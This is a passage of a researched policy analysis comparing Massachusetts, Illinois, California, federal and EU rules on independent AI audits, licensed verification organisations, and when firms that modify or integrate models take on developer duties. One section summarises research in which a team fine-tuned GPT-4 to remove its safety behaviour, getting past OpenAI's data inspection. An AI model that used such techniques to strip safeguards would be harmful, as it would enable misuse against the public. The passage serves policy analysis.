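An Illinois auditor gives its report to the developer, which publishes it. Under the Massachusetts provision, the evaluator would release a public version itself within 30 days of delivering the report, and the developer would have to link to it. Before accepting any job, an auditor or evaluator would also have to certify its independence in writing to both the developer and the attorney general, listing its funding sources and its other recent work for the developer.

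The independence rule is also stricter than the Illinois one. It forbids "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer, which would probably exclude the firm that earns 80% of its income from one client. Developers could still pay market-rate fees if the state hadn't arranged other funding.

### Where the Massachusetts bill stands

The Massachusetts Senate passed the bill just after midnight on 24 July 2026, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The official text of its version is *Amendment S.3228* (2026). The House version, which passed 148 to 2 on 8 July, had no frontier AI provisions, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).

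Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July and had still not agreed in early December. If they don't finish by 5 January 2027, the bill lapses when the session ends. Based on Mendelsohn's account, there is also a real possibility that they will agree on an economic package and drop the AI provisions.

Anthropic supports the Massachusetts bill, while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, describes the bill as an attempt at the strictest state safeguards in the country. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois bill, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* points out. OpenAI was evidently willing to accept a yearly check on its compliance, but not the Massachusetts package,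 which includes repeated outside judgments of OpenAI's models.

### The objection that no audit standards exist

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. Frontier AI has no equivalent rules, and the Illinois Act doesn't appoint anyone to write them.

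Industry groups raised the same problem when they opposed California's AB 1405, and they have made it their main argument against mandatory audits. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) called the Illinois requirement premature, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

CCIA made the same case in Massachusetts with the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA). On 1 July, CCIA and SIIA (2026) warned legislators that an audit clause worded much like the Illinois one could lead to inconsistent evaluations and "process for process's sake". They wanted Massachusetts to first find out whether credible auditors existed and what standards they would apply, and they recommended Virginia's approach of studying a licensing scheme before requiring audits. Six days later, CCIA and SIIA (2026) sent a nearly identical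 letter opposing an audit amendment in the House.

Some of this is persuasive. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same skipped test was a "material" deviation. The clause in the letters would also have taken effect in January 2027, only six months later. But the letters' concern for small businesses and start-ups is misplaced, because the audit duty would have applied only to large frontier developers.

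Illinois legislators addressed parts of the objection before they passed SB 315. Their amendments clarified the auditor's qualifications, the audit's contents and the protection of confidential information, according to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Legislators made the changes in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the emergency management agency and the advocacy group Secure AI. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028, which left about 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits.

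The amendments didn't supply the missing standards, but a compliance audit probably doesn't need a complete set. The auditor can check the developer against the commitments in its own framework and the Act's publication requirements. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the industry's argument weak, which is mostly fair for the Illinois audit.

The objection applies more strongly to model testing. Judging whether a model poses a catastrophic risk takes more than comparing the developer's conduct with its promises, and experts still disagree about how to measure many dangerous abilities. The Massachusetts amendment addresses this by directing the attorney general to publish standards for evaluators' qualifications, explore licensing and help fund new evaluators.

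Even so, the first evaluators could start work months before Massachusetts decides what qualifications they need. The state Senate would give the attorney general a year from the law's effective date to develop that plan, but audits and model evaluations would become mandatory on 1 January 2027, or 180 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

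## What changes when the state licenses or registers evaluators?

Massachusetts may require outside audits before it has settled who is qualified to do them. California is taking these steps in the opposite order. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813, under which the state will designate expert organisations to assess AI risks. Neither law's official summary mentions a duty on developers to hire these auditors or organisations.

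AB 1405 uses registration, which usually requires evaluators to supply some information and pay a fee. SB 813 uses designation, which officially recognises an evaluator's expertise, though evaluators can often work without it. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would use licences, which the government would grant only after assessing the applicant.

### California's register of auditors

California's Government Operations Agency must put an AI Auditor Registry on its website by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Each registered auditor will receive a number and must display it on any advertisement for covered audits. The agency will publish the information auditors supply, set their annual fees and let the public report misconduct.

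After a covered audit, the auditor must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's rules. An auditor can't take the job if a financial, business, employment or other relationship with the client would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also can't prevent its employees from whistleblowing or punish them for it.

One independence rule became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the client while taking part in the audit. An auditor could apparently seek a job with the developer the day after signing the report without breaking any rule. The general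 ban on compromising relationships might still prevent someone who had left the developer a month earlier from auditing it.

The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Removal is a serious threat to a firm that depends on selling covered audits, but it has no effect on an auditor who never registered. In that case the agency would have to rely on the referral.

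Licensed accountants and accounting firms still have to register, but those that meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules on supplying information and on independence. The California Board of Accountancy already regulates them, so the exemption spares them two overlapping sets of rules. If the agency finds that an accounting firm in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the board, which then has to investigate and report back. An accounting firm and another auditor that made the same mistake could therefore answer to different bodies, and the board's experience is in accountancy rather than frontier AI.

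At a legislative hearing on the bill, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses depend on. A witness for the California Chamber of Commerce replied that a register without clear standards "will breed distrust", as Citizen Portal reported. The Chamber is right to worry about the registration number, because the digest mentions no test of technical skill, and a customer who sees the number in an advertisement could mistake it for proof of competence. But a public record of auditors and a place to complain about them would be useful even before anyone agrees on how to audit.

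### What counts as a covered audit

How many evaluators must register depends on what "covered AI audit" means. An earlier version of the bill, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, defined a "covered audit" as an independent outside audit that "any state statute" requires of an AI system or model. Legislators later changed the term and rewrote much of the bill, and the digest of the final law doesn't repeat the definition. The earlier wording is therefore a guide to the law's purpose, but the enacted definition could be wider or narrower.

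The earlier definition covered only audits that the law required. It would have excluded a METR test done at OpenAI's request, an audit demanded by a customer or insurer, an audit by the developer's own staff, and the audits that AI companies have promised the White House.

It is less clear whether California's registration requirement covers audits under the Illinois law. "Any state statute" could include an Illinois statute, although in a California law the phrase more naturally refers to California's own statutes. If it does include Illinois statutes, a San Francisco firm that audited Anthropic under the Illinois law would need a California registration from 2029.

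The definition also referred to an audit "of an AI system or model". An Illinois-style auditor mostly checks whether a company kept its promises, so a developer could argue that such an audit examines the company and not its model. If California imposes a similar duty, legislators would be wise to state explicitly that the auditor must be registered.

As far as the Assembly committee could tell, no California law required independent AI audits as of July 2026, so the earlier definition would have covered no audits. If the enacted definition is similar, the ban on unregistered auditors will have no practical effect until the legislature requires an audit. The legislature has about two years to do that before the register opens. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that bills on independent oversight of frontier developers were among those introduced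 on the first day of the new session.

A definition that covered voluntary audits would have much greater consequences, because evaluators who now sell these audits to developers by private agreement would have to register, pay the fee and follow the independence rules, or stop offering them in California.

### Designated organisations under SB 813

SB 813 gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to take the steps needed to select and regulate independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an IVO is an entity that the agency has designated as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of an AI system or model, and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The agency must convene working groups to help it identify standards and develop its procedures, and must report the groups' findings to the legislature. Each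 IVO must report every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation.

CIO Dive, a trade news site, describes SB 813 as a law about assessing AI models for compliance with state law, but the digest puts more weight on risk. An IVO might therefore assess whether a model could help someone design a pathogen, while an auditor under AB 1405 might check whether a developer had met a legal requirement. An organisation doing both would presumably need both an IVO designation and an auditor registration.

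Under the 2025 version of SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification. If someone sued a developer over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, as long as the model was certified when the harm happened. The person suing would have needed evidence to overcome that presumption.

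The final law has no such presumption. Leaving it out was probably right at this stage, because a certificate with legal value would have tempted developers to look for the most lenient certifier, and nobody yet knows which tests predict real harm. But without it, developers have less reason to hire an IVO. They can still show a favourable assessment to customers or to a judge, but SB 813 doesn't specify how much weight the judge should give it.

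A later version would have linked the two California laws more closely. Auditors who met extra criteria could have become IVOs, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum requirements. That version also relied on a new state commission, but legislators dropped the commission and gave the work to the Government Operations Agency, so one agency will handle both the register and the designations. The designations should come first, which would give the agency about a year to learn from the working groups before it starts registering auditors.

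Virginia and Connecticut have also enacted IVO laws. Virginia's study of a licensing scheme, the approach that CCIA and SIIA recommended to Massachusetts, will serve a similar purpose to California's working groups. Companies that don't want audits may treat every gap the study finds as a reason for another delay.

### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of evaluator

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft had a section on independent verification and defined independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. It would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. According to Newsweek, nobody formally introduced the draft. In July, the same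 two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act instead.

That bill had three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In comments that Capitol Releases collected, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, called it "meaningfully better" than the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, praised its "strong auditing provisions" but still wanted changes.

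According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's November revision still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text on Trahan's website details the licensing rules, but the revision may have changed some of them.

The July bill sorts developers by revenue and AI spending. A large frontier developer would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor wouldn't need a licence. The rules on competence, fees and financial interests closely match those in Illinois, but the federal auditor would have the right to access staff and computer systems as well as documents. Penalties could also be much higher than in Illinois, where the maximum for a first violation is $1 million in total. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) puts the federal penalties at up to $1 million per violation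 per day, so a developer 90 days late in hiring its auditor could owe up to $90 million.

A very large frontier developer would have to hire a licensed IVO. It would still need the ordinary audit, because the definition of a large developer has no upper limit. The auditor would check whether the company had kept its promises, and the IVO would assess whether those promises and the company's overall safeguards were good enough. The IVO's work would also cover models that the company used only internally.

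"Good enough" has an unusual definition in the July text. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each of them is. Suppose that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster costing $2 trillion. The expected loss is

$2 trillion × 0.001 = $2 billion a year

On a simple comparison, the same safeguards would pass for a model with expected benefits of $10 billion a year but fail for an equally dangerous model with expected benefits of $1 billion. A developer could therefore pass by making its model more useful instead of safer.

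The bill doesn't direct IVOs to calculate expected losses this way or specify whose benefits to count. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance, and in this example that difference would decide whether the less useful model passed. Two competent IVOs could therefore study the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

An IVO would have to send a report to the developer and the government at least every six months. Both would receive it at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the findings first. The IVO's lead partner would certify that the report was accurate and left out nothing material, and that the IVO was qualified and had no conflicts of interest. If the developer had limited the IVO's access in any important way, the report would have to describe the limit.

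Very large developers might not face this duty for some time. It would start a year after the government first licensed an IVO with room for a client, and would never start if no applicant qualified. If Congress passed the July text in March 2027 and the first IVO got its licence a year later, developers would have until March 2029 to hire one.

### What an applicant would have to show

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licences. Each applicant would submit a plan explaining how it would assess developers, including its benchmarks, metrics and methods. The plan would also cover how the IVO would prescribe fixes and check that developers had made them, how it would keep its methods up to date, which subcontractors it would use, and what technical qualifications its staff had.

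For example, an applicant might propose to measure whether a model helps novices do laboratory work on viruses. It would need to explain what result would worry it, what it would tell the developer to change, and how it would then retest the model. It would also need a way to replace the test once every new model scored near the maximum.

The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that "every element" of the plan was adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assessed had acceptable safeguards. No known method can guarantee that yet, so an official who read the standard literally might never license anyone. In practice, the Under Secretary would probably accept the best available methods, perhaps on the advice of the expert panels the bill provides for.

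Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, likes this design because it doesn't write one testing method into law, so competing IVOs could improve their methods as the science advances. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the bill uses specialists' expertise and greater capacity, while the Department of Commerce sets the licensing criteria and steps in only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

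Both arguments depend on how strictly the Under Secretary judges the plans. With no binding federal safety standards, the approved plans would largely determine how safe a very large developer had to be. Developers would also choose their own IVOs. If one approved plan involved three weeks of difficult tests and another three days of easy ones, a developer in a hurry would prefer the second.

Applicants would also have to demonstrate "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", which is stricter than independence from a particular client. But every company required to hire an IVO would belong to that industry, and many people who know how to test frontier models work in it. In the rules on conflicts of interest, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an IVO can depend on developers' fees for its income and whether it can hire someone who left Google DeepMind last year.

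Small specialists could take part without their own licence. A biosecurity laboratory with ten staff could do the biological tests as an IVO's subcontractor, but it would have to meet all the IVO's obligations for that work, including those on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The IVO would remain fully responsible for the assessment.

### How an IVO could lose its licence

The July text lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence. Most concern the IVO's conduct: a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, a loss of independence, or a breach of its other duties. An IVO could also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

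Finally, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level of safeguards. To keep the licence, it would have to prove that it had reported the relevant weakness and recommended an adequate fix. It would also have to prove that the failure happened because the developer didn't make that fix, and that flaws in the IVO's own work didn't contribute.

| What happened | Would the IVO keep its licence? |
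| --- | --- |
| It missed the weakness because its testing was careless | No |
| It tested carefully, but no known method would have found the weakness | No |
| It reported the weakness but recommended no adequate fix | No |
| It reported the weakness, and the developer made the recommended fix, which didn't work | No |
| It reported the weakness and an adequate fix, which the developer ignored | Yes, if the IVO's own work didn't contribute to the failure |

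This clause has no defence for an IVO that did everything a competent expert would have done and still missed something, so it treats that IVO the same as a careless one. Careful testing still helps, because an IVO is more likely to report a weakness it has looked for properly.

It also gives IVOs a reason to report too much. Suppose that a licence is worth $50 million to an IVO and that investigating one more possible weakness and writing it up costs $20,000. If the report were certain to save the licence, the IVO would gain on average from including any weakness with more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of causing a failure:

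$20,000 ÷ $50 million = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500

The report protects the IVO's licence only if the developer ignores the recommended fix. If developers ignore one recommendation in ten, the break-even chance rises to 1 in 250, which is still low enough that the IVO would write a very long report. Developers may also ignore more recommendations when reports are long, which would make the exception easier to use. An IVO would also be safer recommending an expensive fix that the developer was likely to reject than a cheap one that the developer would adopt but that might not work.

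Some parts of the bill would limit this. A vague warning that a model "may assist cyberattacks" probably wouldn't count as identifying the relevant weakness, and an item would help the IVO only if it came with an adequate fix. The Under Secretary would receive every report and could notice an IVO that listed 300 problems without saying which ones mattered. Developers, who choose and pay the IVO, would also resist long lists, but this would discourage useful warnings along with useless ones.

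The bill's definitions also don't explain the word "verified." An IVO that listed weaknesses without concluding that the safeguards were acceptable could argue that it had verified nothing, so the clause didn't apply. Cautious lawyers would then advise IVOs to avoid the clear verdicts that officials most need from them.

Under the clause, the Under Secretary could revoke a licence before anyone had been hurt if a model's safeguards were found to be too weak. After a disaster, the IVO could still argue that the safeguards had been acceptable because the model's expected benefits had outweighed its risks.

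Overall, the clause rewards thorough documentation more than careful work. Fathom is right that a government should be able to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field", but Congress could keep that power and still protect an IVO that had followed its approved plan with reasonable care. An unforeseeable failure could then lead to a review of the plan, while careless IVOs could lose their licences. The Under Secretary, who can set minimum requirements for assessments, could also require IVOs to rank their findings by severity, so that the most serious weakness didn't appear late in a long report.

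### The office that would run it

All of this would depend on the Under Secretary's office. The blog post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text creates the Under Secretary's position in a single line among the definitions. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue rules on developers' frameworks and IVO licensing, and define which changes to a model or framework are important enough to trigger further duties. The office would also have to set up channels for incident reports and, later, judge applicants' testing methods.

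Six months is very little time to hire specialists and write three sets of rules, particularly when AI companies can pay the same specialists far more. A weak office might approve poor plans because it couldn't see what was wrong with them. It might also be so slow that no IVO got a licence, and the duty on very large developers wouldn't take effect until one did.

### Government evaluators and evaluators inside companies

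The government could also do the testing itself. On 19 November the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the plan behind the SAFE AI Act, now a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

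Using government evaluators would remove the client relationship that makes it so difficult to guarantee IVOs' independence. A company couldn't replace a government evaluator with a friendlier one or threaten to stop paying. Evaluations would also be better timed. Under the July FRONTIER text, if an IVO reported in January and July, a developer could release a new model between reports, in March. Under the SAFE AI Act, an evaluator would have to test that model before its release.

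The government would need enough people who could keep up with the companies' own researchers, and no competing organisations would be there to expose its mistakes. Evaluators who work in a company's offices every day may also come to share its outlook, a familiar worry about bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

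Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would combine government approval before release with testing by IVOs, so the government could block a model without employing enough experts to examine every model. But it would still rely on the IVOs' evidence, so it could approve a dangerous model if an IVO missed the danger.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for a law requiring "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. California legislators have since received a similar proposal, a December bill that PYMNTS described as placing independent safety auditors inside frontier developers. These auditors could watch a training run as it happened instead of reading about it months later. But if developers chose and paid them, they would need the same protection from their clients as any other auditor. California's new register offers some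 of that protection, but only for audits that AB 1405 covers.

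## When does a company that builds on another's model become bound?

An evaluator can examine only the model that a developer hands over. A modifier may retrain that model a month later, and an integrator decides which tools and data it can use. If a law binds only developers and evaluators, the developer has to anticipate these later changes and choices. Some laws therefore include tests for when a company that builds on the model takes on its own duties.

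### How modifiers and integrators can raise the risk

Fine-tuning can undo a developer's safety training at low cost and leave most of the model's abilities intact. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a team that fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own interface until it acted on harmful instructions. The team got past several defences, including OpenAI's inspection of the training data. Other researchers found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets could also weaken a model's safeguards, so a company that modifies a model may make it more dangerous without realising it.

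Companies can also make a model more capable after its release. Davidson and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Williams and colleagues, compared techniques for doing this with increases in training compute. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some techniques need no training, so an integrator can use them without changing the model's weights. In scaffolding, for example, a program structures the model's reasoning and passes work between several copies of it. These measurements come from older models, so they are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain.

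Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which modifying a model led to concrete harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification was the cause. Their most plausible examples are deepfakes made with altered image generators.

There are also many modifiers. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, reportedly hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently altered versions of others. A law that covered every modifier would mostly regulate harmless businesses, so the threshold legislators choose matters a great deal.

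One example makes it easier to compare their answers. Suppose a developer has trained a base model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and three unrelated firms build on it:

- Firm A only calls the model through an interface.
- Firm B fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations.
- Firm C trains it further with 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

At the chip speed assumed earlier and a rent of $2 per chip-hour, firm B spends about $14,000 on computing and firm C about $167 million.

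### SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, set a separate threshold for companies that modified existing models. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million in computing. The company would then have had the same duties as one that trained a covered model from scratch.

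At $2 per chip-hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so the cost test would have made no difference until the price fell below about 48 cents per chip-hour. The bill would have covered Firm C, which used four times the required computing, but not Firm B, which used one three-thousandth of it.

Below the threshold, the bill called most altered versions "covered model derivatives" and required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. The developer's safety plan had to explain how its tests accounted for "post-training modifications", which included removing safeguards, giving the model access to tools or data, and building it into other software. The developer would have had to consider firm A's product, although firm A would have had no duties.

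The drafting left a gap because, on a literal reading, a fine-tuned copy below the compute threshold counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Firm B's $14,000 version would have been neither a new covered model nor a derivative, unless firm B also combined it with other software. Legislators are very unlikely to have meant to leave out the cheapest modifications, since almost anybody can afford them.

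### Whose computing counts in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act?

Under SB 53's definition of a frontier model, the total computing power must include "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The law has no separate threshold for modifiers.

The rule clearly stops a developer from staying under the threshold by dividing its own training into stages. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. But the rule doesn't specify what happens when another company did the original training.

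Under a total-compute reading, everything that went into the model counts, whoever paid for it. Firm B's version comes to

3 × 10^26 + 10^22 = 3.0001 × 10^26

which is well over the threshold of 10^26. By fine-tuning the model, firm B has arguably trained a frontier model and become a frontier developer.

Under an own-compute reading, only firm B's own 10^22 operations count. That is one ten-thousandth of the threshold, so firm B has no duties. Firm C is a frontier developer under both readings, with 4.2 × 10^26 operations under the total-compute reading and 1.2 × 10^26 under the own-compute reading.

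The choice matters most to large companies outside the AI industry. Under the total-compute reading, firm B would have only the lighter duties if it were a start-up, but if it were a bank with $2 billion in revenue, a $14,000 project would make it a large frontier developer with all the heavier duties. According to METR, Illinois law has the same scope, so the bank might also need a yearly audit there.

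The own-compute reading of SB 53 is stronger. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model, which suggests that only the company's own computing counts. The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it. A company that modifies another's model often couldn't tell under the total-compute reading, because it may not know how much computing power the original developer used.

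On the other side, the counting rule refers to a "preceding" model without requiring that the same company made it, and courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. A frontier model without safeguards is also just as dangerous no matter who paid for the first training run.

The own-compute reading is awkward too, because it could give California a frontier model with no frontier developer. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 4 × 10^25. The finished model is over the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has used that many operations. A company might try to arrange this by dividing the training between two subsidiaries, because SB 53 explicitly combines affiliates' revenue but not their computing.

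The July text of the FRONTIER Act had nearly the same counting rule. It defined a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications". This definition lacks SB 53's wording about what the person has used, so the total-compute reading is more plausible.

It would do less damage there, though. To count as a large frontier developer, a company would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the previous 36 months. The bank wouldn't qualify unless it also met the spending threshold, and Firm C's $167 million of computing wouldn't be enough on its own.

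The July text also defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, such as releasing the weights or adding a new feature, that makes a fresh risk assessment necessary. The definition has little to do with computing (publishing weights takes almost none), so it adds little to the count. It is more useful for deciding when an existing developer must make new disclosures.

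### Europe's one-third test

The EU AI Act calls the developer of a general-purpose model its "provider". The Act recognises that other companies may modify such models but doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models). The Commission treats the use of more than one-third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change.

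The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D shows what this means in practice. Further training usually leaves the number of weights, N, unchanged, so the ratio depends only on the data:

(6 × N × D_new) ÷ (6 × N × D_old) = D_new ÷ D_old

A modifier therefore meets the test if it trains the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer used. For a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, that is about 5.7 trillion. The European Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally.

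In the example, one-third of the base model's original compute is 10^26 operations. Firm C becomes a provider because it used 40% of the original compute, while Firm B does not because it used about 0.003%.

If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission replaces that figure with the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier then becomes a provider if it uses more than one-third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, the limit is one-third of 10^23. This fallback can be far stricter than the main test, so modifiers have a good reason to ask developers for the figure. A firm that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the base model in the example would not have a provider's duties if it knew the true figure, but would have them if it had to use the fallback, because the limit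 would be thirty times lower.

A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model by modifying it has fairly light duties. It must document its changes. Its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

Firm C would have much more to do, because its base model is over the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would have to notify the Commission, evaluate its version, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of many smaller modifications.

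The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the test, but expects more to do so as companies use more computing power on them. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The FAQ presents one-third as the dividing line, but the guidelines call it "indicative". If firm B used its 10^22 operations to remove every safeguard, the Commission could still argue that firm B had significantly changed the model's systemic risk. Firm B could answer that it had relied on the published figure. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

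It may also be unclear who made the modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface, the developer usually keeps the altered weights on its own computers. Under the guidelines, control over the weights may be an important factor, so the developer might remain responsible for a version its customer designed.

Integrators usually fall outside the rules for model providers. The company that supplied the model is its provider, and the integrator may be the provider of the finished AI system, a role with separate duties. However, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the places where customers may use its model, and an integrator sells a product containing it in the EU anyway, the Commission treats the integrator as the model's provider. The integrator could then have all the duties of a systemic-risk provider, even though it didn't train the model.

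These rules appear to be current. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are dated 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026, but the matching day and month suggest a mistake rather than a new version.

### Tests that depend on use

Article 25 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose between job applicants, regardless of training compute. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy, another company can take on the duties of the system's provider by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

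Suppose a company buys a chatbot meant for answering customers' questions and starts using it to rank job applicants. It has changed the chatbot's purpose, so it takes on a provider's duties even though the weights are the same. According to datalawgy, the original seller can't avoid those duties by forbidding a use in its terms of service if its marketing promotes that use.

Article 25 will have little practical effect for a while. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that EU legislators postponed compliance with the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. They did so in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that has applied since 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown. In June, the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification and how companies along the chain should share responsibility.

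Colorado's test also depends on use. *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. A company becomes a developer if it "intentionally and substantially modifies" a tool so that the bill covers it. The modification must materially change the tool's intended, advertised or configured use.

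If a software firm reconfigures a general chatbot to score loan applicants and sells it to banks, it is a developer. It must tell the banks about the tool's intended uses, its known limitations, the kinds of data behind it and any important changes. The banks are deployers. They must tell applicants about the tool, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

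In Colorado, when a modifier changes the use of a tool that the law already covers, the previous developer no longer counts as a developer. The company that trained the underlying model will usually have no duties either, because the law exempts a component's maker if the maker doesn't know that someone has built the component into a covered tool. The Colorado General Assembly has thus put the duties on the companies that know how the tool works in practice, which makes sense for unfair loan decisions but less so for dangerous abilities that come from the original training.

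This law replaces Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which would have required developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The 2024 Act will never take effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

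Enforcement will probably start later than that. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that a court has stayed enforcement of both the old law and the new one until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state finishes its rules, which are due by 1 January. If the attorney general uses all the available time, enforcement is unlikely before February 2027.

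### Who has duties in the example?

| Law or bill | Firm A (calls the model) | Firm B (10^22 operations) | Firm C (1.2 × 10^26 operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No duties | No duties | Developer of a new covered model |
| SB 53 (California) | No duties | None on the own-compute reading; frontier developer on the total-compute reading | Frontier developer; large if its revenue exceeds $500 million |
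| FRONTIER Act (July text) | No duties | Same two answers as under SB 53 | Frontier developer; duties depend on revenue and AI spending |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | No model duties, unless the developer excluded the EU | Almost certainly none | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Article 25 (EU) and Colorado | Depends on use | Depends on use | Depends on use |

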